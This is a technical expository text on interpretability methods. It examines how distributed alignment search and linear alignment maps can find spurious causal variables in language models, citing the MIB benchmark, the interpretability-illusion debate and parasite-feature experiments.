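The 2025 benchmark MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, has more safeguards. It includes a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set, and a private test set. Researchers can use the private set only by submitting their maps, so they can't pick a layer by repeatedly checking scores on it.

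For the IOI task, 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places were divided into four groups before 10,000 examples were generated from each group. The four sets therefore share no names, objects, places or templates. Testing a map on a held-out set introduces new names and new templates at once, so a failure would not show which of the two caused it.

Mueller and colleagues test two variables on this task in GPT-2, the identity and the position of the repeated name. They measure the squared error between the model's preference for one name over the other and the preference that the algorithm predicts, so lower is better. For position, DAS has an error of 2.20 and a learned selection of neurons has 2.22. For identity, DAS has 2.08 and the neurons have 2.35. Swapping the complete outputs of the attention heads gives 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. The rotation in DAS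 therefore improves on selecting neurons for identity, but barely does for position, the variable closest to the ABAB and ABBA pattern.

The benchmark's other tasks use IIA, and Mueller and colleagues report both the best layer and the average over all layers. The average is less flattering, but the choice of layer can't inflate it. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | DAS |
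|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: answer letter | 68% | 85% | 88% |
| Science questions: answer position | 47% | 69% | 74% |
| Object colours: answer letter | 77% | 86% | 94% |
| Object colours: answer position | 46% | 66% | 77% |
| Continent of a city | 53% | 68% | 75% |
| Country of a city | 47% | 53% | 58% |
| Language of a city | 47% | 58% | 63% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 35% | 47% | 54% |

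DAS has the highest average in every row. At the best layer, though, the whole activation scores 100% for both answer letters, which is as good as DAS or slightly better. The averages show that DAS can isolate the variable in many layers instead of one or two, an advantage that isn't visible in the best-layer scores.

Selecting neurons is a fairer comparison for DAS than swapping everything, because it also trains on counterfactual pairs. It has far fewer ways to fit them, since it can only keep or drop each neuron. DAS beats it by 3 to 11 points, so most of what DAS achieves on these tasks doesn't require a rotation. The margin is still good evidence that the rotation's extra freedom finds something real, as long as the scores come from data not used in training.

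### A search that found no carry

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also studies carrying in addition. Its low scores with Boundless DAS were an earlier example of a failed search. It uses two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after fine-tuning on example answers and one after all later training. Each pair consists of two four-digit additions that differ in whether the tens or hundreds column receives a carry, and a successful swap changes only that column's digit.

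The procedure closely follows the rules for tuning. The author trained the maps on 1,024 pairs, used 256 tuning pairs to choose among four layers, two word positions and three seeds, and only then ran the chosen map on 64 held-out pairs.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace dimension, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| IIA on the tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
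| IIA on the held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Swaps that changed the target digit | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| Swaps that preserved all other digits | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores of 9.4% and 12.5% are six and eight pairs out of 64. With so few successes, the increase could easily be due to chance.

The map scores low on both the tuning pairs and the held-out pairs, whereas a map that had overfitted to the tuning pairs would score well on them and badly on the held-out pairs. The map could still have memorised its training pairs, because a subspace of 2,137 dimensions has about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 4,000 for each training pair. Memorising would leave the other two scores just as low. Only the IIA on the 1,024 training pairs could show whether it did, and the paper gives scores only for the other two sets. The results do show that the search found no alignment worth testing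 for generalisation.

The size of the subspaces supports the same conclusion. In Alpaca, the learned blocks shrank to 5–10% of the activation when the search succeeded, while these subspaces still cover half of it.

Two simpler interventions also failed. Replacing the entire layer 27 activations of the eight words or word fragments before the column's calculation did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs. Pushing activations along the direction that a linear probe uses to read the carry had no measurable effect. The probe did read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value.

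So the model has some information about the carry, but nobody has found a location where changing the carry changes the answer correctly. The paper lists possible reasons, including a carry spread over many words or layers, a non-linear representation, searching the wrong locations, poor optimisation, and a model that doesn't use carries in this way. These models also write out their working, often with phrases such as "carry over 1", so a simpler explanation may be that a change to one activation has no effect because the model can reread the carry from its own text.

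### Inputs outside the test

A map that passes every held-out test may still describe the network wrongly. Suppose a network receives two truth values, p and q, copies p into its hidden layer and outputs the copy, while the hypothesised algorithm stores and outputs q. If p and q are equal in all the data, the algorithm predicts the result of every swap correctly, and IIA is 100% on both training and test pairs, even though the network never uses q. The error appears only when p and q differ. For the input (True, False), for example, the network outputs True and the algorithm outputs False.

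Real tasks contain the same kind of coincidence. In IOI sentences with two names, the pattern is ABBA exactly when the right answer is the first name. A subspace that represents the order of the names would therefore get the same IIA as one that represents which of the two names to output, however the researcher divides the names and templates. To tell them apart, researchers need a different kind of sentence, such as one where a third person does the giving.

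No finite set of tests can rule out different behavior on untested inputs or swaps. For any network and any list of tested inputs and swaps, someone could build a second network that gets the same scores but has an extra component, inactive throughout the list, that changes the output elsewhere. Extending a result beyond the tested inputs therefore requires assuming that no such component changes the output on the new inputs, which is reasonable for inputs like those tested and less so for others.

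Held-out pairs also have the same limitation as training pairs, because every score comes from an intervention. At the third layer of the trained equality network, the RevNet was nearly perfect on new pairs, although the network had finished comparing the equalities by then. Testing on new inputs cannot reveal that the network had already finished, because the map performs the same computation on them as on the training inputs.

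Researchers can at least state which inputs a result covers. Wu and colleagues kept the two boundary prices between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes otherwise. Their evidence that Alpaca checks the boundaries applies to intervals in that range, and Alpaca may well do something else when the prices are only a few cents apart.

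## Spurious variables that linear maps can find

A linear alignment map that swaps a single coordinate can work on new sentences with new names and still describe a variable that the network does not use. This can happen when activations differ between inputs along one direction and a different direction affects the output. If the map combines the two directions, swapping the coordinate turns a difference along the first into a change along the second, although the network itself never connects them.

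### A pathway that opens only during the swap

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it stays at zero for every input but would change the output if an intervention gave it another value. The third neuron carries x to the output.

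| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the third neuron swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the diagonal of the first two swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The source and base differ by (4, 0, 4). A swap along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the base by (2, 2, 0). The second neuron then adds 4 to the output, so the network gives 5, as it does when the researcher swaps the third neuron. IIA is 100% for both swaps.

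Swapping activations along a direction changes the output only if the base and source activations differ along that direction and the direction affects the output. On the diagonal, the difference comes from the first neuron and the effect on the output comes from the second. Makelov and colleagues prove that such a swap is strongest when the disconnected and dormant directions contribute equally, so that the learned direction is at 45° to both.

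### Name order in GPT-2

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads, and then the output of a feed-forward network called an MLP, to a running total called the residual stream. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 handles the order of the names. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write it to the residual stream, heads in later layers read it, and the layer 8 MLP in between contributes almost nothing. But that MLP has many disconnected directions. A matrix turns its 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions affect nothing later.

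Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences had a new template and new names, objects and places. The first score below is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the swap removes. At 100% the preference is gone, and a negative score means it grew. The second score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the other name.

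| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of the preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect, as it would in the small network.

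The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Every direction there is connected to some later part of the model, so the researchers counted as connected only what the three main name-copying heads can read. They also calculated which direction most changes these heads' attention, without training on the model's outputs. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found a real variable in the residual stream and a spurious one in the MLP, using the same task and the same kind of map.

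The problem persisted with a larger subspace. With 100 dimensions in the MLP, DAS removed 62% of the preference and flipped 13% of the answers. The researchers then split each of the 100 directions into its connected and disconnected parts and swapped the resulting 200 directions, so that a difference in one part could no longer cause a change in the other. The scores fell to 17% and 2%.

Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights. They then took the change that the swap caused in this MLP's output and added it to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the preference than the direction in the trained MLP did. The effect therefore depends less on what the MLP has learned than on its position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating parts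 of a network.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but deny that they are illusions. When they repeated the experiment, one direction reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They would read an IIA of 4% as a failed search, because they had seen about 85% in Alpaca even on altered prompts.

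They also criticise the preference score. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the swap lowers it to 50.25%, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the score because several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Still, both groups locate the variable in the residual stream, and a researcher who required a high IIA would not have been misled by the MLP result.

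The deeper disagreement is about disconnected directions, which have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues argue that nothing prevents earlier layers from using these directions, so a real variable can lie partly along them. In their example, the third neuron of the small network does carry x. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping only the first part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The test that classified the MLP direction as an illusion would therefore classify the third neuron as one too.

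This calculation depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length, but the swap formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5 and so removes the loss entirely, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. The spurious diagonal then passes the test too, because this network has only one connected direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. Either way, the test cannot separate real from spurious directions in a network this small. It may work better in GPT-2's MLP, where the connected part has 768 dimensions.

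Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden coordinates gives the diagonal the role of the third neuron. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, and attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. The MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel out, which would explain why swapping all of it has so little effect. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that such cancellation happens in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

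A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is more open to criticism. It trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions often worked, but they failed when their disconnected parts were removed. Wu and colleagues object that training and testing on a single pair risks overfitting, and that the only algorithm tested is "return the source's answer". Both objections are fair, but the experiment does support a narrower warning about model editing, that changing a fact through an MLP does not show that the MLP stored it.

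### What counts as setting a variable

The two groups agree on most of the numbers, so their dispute is largely about which swaps count as setting a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) analyses the general form of this problem. In its example, a researcher believes that A causes B and predicts that fixing B at 5 will leave A unchanged. A colleague does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. The researcher can always reply that the colleague must have intervened on A as well, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction.

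Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it produces the result the model predicts, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes every test. They also list four requirements that each look reasonable, such as that an action with the same effect as an intervention should count as that intervention. Any rule that meets all four is equivalent to the rule above, so a model is testable only under a rule that violates at least one of them.

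In DAS, the action is overwriting a subspace, and the intervention is setting the algorithm's variable. Training searches for a subspace where the two have the same effect, which is close to the circular rule. With unrestricted maps the test becomes fully circular, because nearly any algorithm that solves the task passes. A linear map can still fail, so its success is informative, but how informative depends on which swaps the researcher was willing to accept beforehand. Makelov and colleagues require a swap to work through directions that carry the variable in ordinary runs, while Wu and colleagues require only the right behaviour under a reliable set of swaps. More data from the same swaps would not settle which requirement is right.

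### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader class of spurious variables that don't require a disconnected direction. A variable in an algorithm has an input side, which determines its value for each input, and an output side, which determines what it changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* likewise ties what an internal state represents to both its causes and its effects. A parasite feature takes its input side and output side from different places in the network.

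A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction on the input side with a steering direction on the output side. The two classes of input lie on opposite sides of a gap along the discriminative direction. A large enough push along the steering direction gives one of two kinds of output, depending on which way the push goes. The two directions must be causally independent, meaning that the network does not use the first to control the second.

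That independence is hard to define in a neural network, so Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which they think should generally be sufficient. The first is that the two directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number in English. The second is that the directions don't interact in the network's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary between outputs. Neither condition is necessary, because a network can process related properties separately or cancel an interaction between two directions.

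The directions that Makelov and colleagues found are a special case of this definition. In a parasite feature, the discriminative direction can hold information that the network uses for something else, and the steering direction can be active in ordinary runs. The two directions need not be perpendicular. The objection that real variables may lie partly along disconnected directions doesn't apply, because the variable is spurious for a different reason.

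### Making gender control the verb

Suppose a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. A researcher then tests a false algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

In this example, each activation has two coordinates, (gender, number). Gender is −3 for masculine and 3 for feminine. Number is −1 for a singular subject, and the model chooses "are" when the number coordinate is above 0. The base, "The man next to the counter", and the source, "The woman next to the counter", are both singular. The table shows swaps along the 45° direction for this gender scale and a smaller one.

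| Gender values | Base | Source | After the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | are |
| ±3 | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −4) | is |
| ±1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | on the boundary |

In the first row, source and base differ by (6, 0). The swap turns this into a change of (3, 3), which takes the number coordinate from −1 to 2 and makes the verb plural. When gender is only ±1, the change is (1, 1), which takes the number coordinate just to the boundary.

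No other rotation would do better. As with the random BERT, the new activation must lie on the sphere whose diameter runs from base to source, so the swap can move it sideways by at most half the distance between them. With gender at ±1, this limit is 1, however many coordinates the researcher swaps. A rotation can therefore exploit the gender neuron only if the neuron's value varies enough relative to the shift needed to change the verb.

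A general linear map can rescale the change that a swap makes to the activation, because it can measure along one direction and write along another. Suppose the map measures gender and adds (1, 1.5) to the activation for each unit of difference. With gender at ±1, the difference is 2, so the swap adds (2, 3) to the base and gives (1, 2). The verb is now plural, although gender varies no more than before.

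As in the small RevNet example, neither kind of map can correct the answer when base and source share the variable's value. If both subjects are singular and feminine, the swap changes nothing and the model still answers "is" instead of "are". This limits IIA to 75% if the four combinations of base and source gender are equally common.

### When such a map must exist

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can join the two directions when the inputs are far enough apart. Call the distance that the swap moves the activation along the steering direction, for each unit of difference along the discriminative one, its gain. The gain has to satisfy

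(m + t) / 2s < gain < g / w

where the quantities are:

- s, the smallest distance of any input from the midpoint between the two classes, along the discriminative direction
- w, the largest difference between two inputs of the same class, along the discriminative direction
- m, the largest distance of any input from the midpoint, along the steering direction
- t, the distance from the midpoint at which the output changes, along the steering direction
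- g, the smallest distance between any input and that threshold

The lower limit ensures that a swap between classes pushes every base across the threshold. The upper limit keeps swaps within a class from pushing any base across, since a large gain also amplifies small differences between inputs of the same class. A suitable map exists whenever the lower limit is below the upper one, unless the two directions lie on the same line.

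A rotation can't have arbitrary gain, so the theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. The classes must be far apart, with s greater than m + t. The variation within each class, summed over both directions, must also be less than 2g. In the gender example, m is 1 and t is close to 0, so gender values of ±3 meet the first condition but values of ±1 do not.

For pairs in the same class, the proofs show only that the swap doesn't change the output. An unchanged output is correct only if the network already agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs. The gender algorithm doesn't meet this requirement, but an algorithm for a task the network solves can, and such a case is much harder to recognise.

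### Two maps and two language models

Sutter and colleagues ran DAS with two kinds of linear map. The first was a rotation, after which they swapped one coordinate. The second was a rotation followed by a small linear map on the first two coordinates, after which they swapped the first coordinate.

For a one-coordinate swap, the second map is as flexible as any invertible linear map, although they describe it as only marginally more expressive than a rotation. Any pair of measuring and writing directions lies in a common plane, and the rotation can move that plane onto the first two coordinates. For this swap, the second map therefore has twice as many free parameters as the rotation.

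The first task tested the false rule about gender and verbs in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The maps were trained on 400 sentence pairs and scored on 50 held-out pairs, with swaps at the last token of the subject. For same-gender pairs, the target was no change rather than the verb the false algorithm gives. This avoids the problem with two feminine subjects. Because several continuations can be grammatical, the score was the log odds-ratio from *CausalGym* rather than IIA. The more flexible map had strong effects across layers and did best at layer 4. Rotations had weaker but noticeable effects.

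The same comparison on two other models gave these scores at the best layer:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.5 means the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 12. That may not change the preferred verb if the model strongly favoured the other one. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the more flexible map, so rotations may also find parasite features there, although Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

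The second task, taken from MIB, was to find the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of the sums right. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer after swapping in the source's carry should be 81. The carry is a serious hypothesis, unlike the gender rule, but rotations had reached only 65% accuracy at the best layer.

With 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items, the more flexible map reached an IIA of at least 96.6% at layer 20. A researcher looking only at IIA would probably conclude that the carry was present and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

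### Signs that the variable is a parasite

Three further tests suggest otherwise. In the first, Sutter and colleagues kept the distinction between sums with and without a carry, but trained the swap to change the answer by a number other than 10. A carry that changes the answer by 3, for example, makes no arithmetical sense. Yet the map reached at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9, so its success with 10 is not evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

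The second test examines the plane formed by the two coordinates. The researchers moved randomly chosen test inputs to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For both the carry and the false gender rule, the original inputs sat in the middle, where the output did not change. One diagonal separated the two classes, and the other separated the two kinds of changed output. We would expect this if the map had joined a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction.

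For comparison, they applied the same kind of map to ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use. Singular and plural subjects already fell in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so a single direction both separated the inputs and controlled the output. The plot is easy to make for two coordinates, but a subspace with hundreds of dimensions would need a different method.

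The third test removes the plane from the activations. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model therefore hardly needs the plane to add. This alone is not conclusive, because language models can compensate for missing components, and Sutter and colleagues report no matching ablation for a variable known to be real. They also note that Llama may still have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

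### Whether the earlier safeguards would expose them

Using linear maps and small subspaces does not rule out spurious variables. Both parasite experiments used a linear map and swapped one coordinate, and the spurious direction in GPT-2's MLP was found with a rotation. Restricting the map to rotations did help in the addition experiment, where the score was a doubtful 65% with a rotation alone and a convincing 96.6% or more with the extra linear step. But by the theorem for rotations, this protection depends on the scale of the activations, which researchers do not control.

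Testing on held-out pairs did not expose the variables, even when the words were new. The direction in GPT-2's MLP kept its effect with new names and a new template. Sutter and colleagues ran a stricter test in Llama with sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative, using only whether the sentence was about food or entertainment. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or adjectives, but swaps between topics still multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 37. The combination of two directions works for new words because each direction does.

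False targets can expose these variables if they keep the real classes of input and change only the effect on the output. The additions with the wrong number did this, and the map fit them almost as easily as it should fit a real target. The "dog" and "give" control in *CausalGym* worked the same way. Shuffled labels would probably miss a parasite feature. No direction separates the shuffled classes, so the map would fail on them, and this failure would wrongly reassure the researcher.

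Swapping the whole MLP activation showed that the direction was spurious, since swapping the direction alone had a large effect and swapping the whole activation had almost none. The gender rule should fail this check too, because copying everything from a singular feminine subject leaves the verb singular. It should also fail without any swap, since the model gives "is" for a woman where the rule predicts "are". Neither check helps much with the carry, because the carry algorithm gives the right answer to every ordinary sum and a full swap copies the source's digits along with its carry.

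Random-weight controls have been only partly tested. Replacing the MLP in GPT-2 with a random one left the spurious effect intact, which correctly showed that the effect was weak evidence about what the MLP had learned. Sutter and colleagues did not search for parasite features in fully untrained networks. Such features would probably score higher in trained networks, because training gives a network clean distinctions between inputs and strong control over its outputs. A map could combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with one that controls outputs in the trained network, and find nothing comparable in the random one. The gap between their scores would then look like evidence for a variable that neither network uses.
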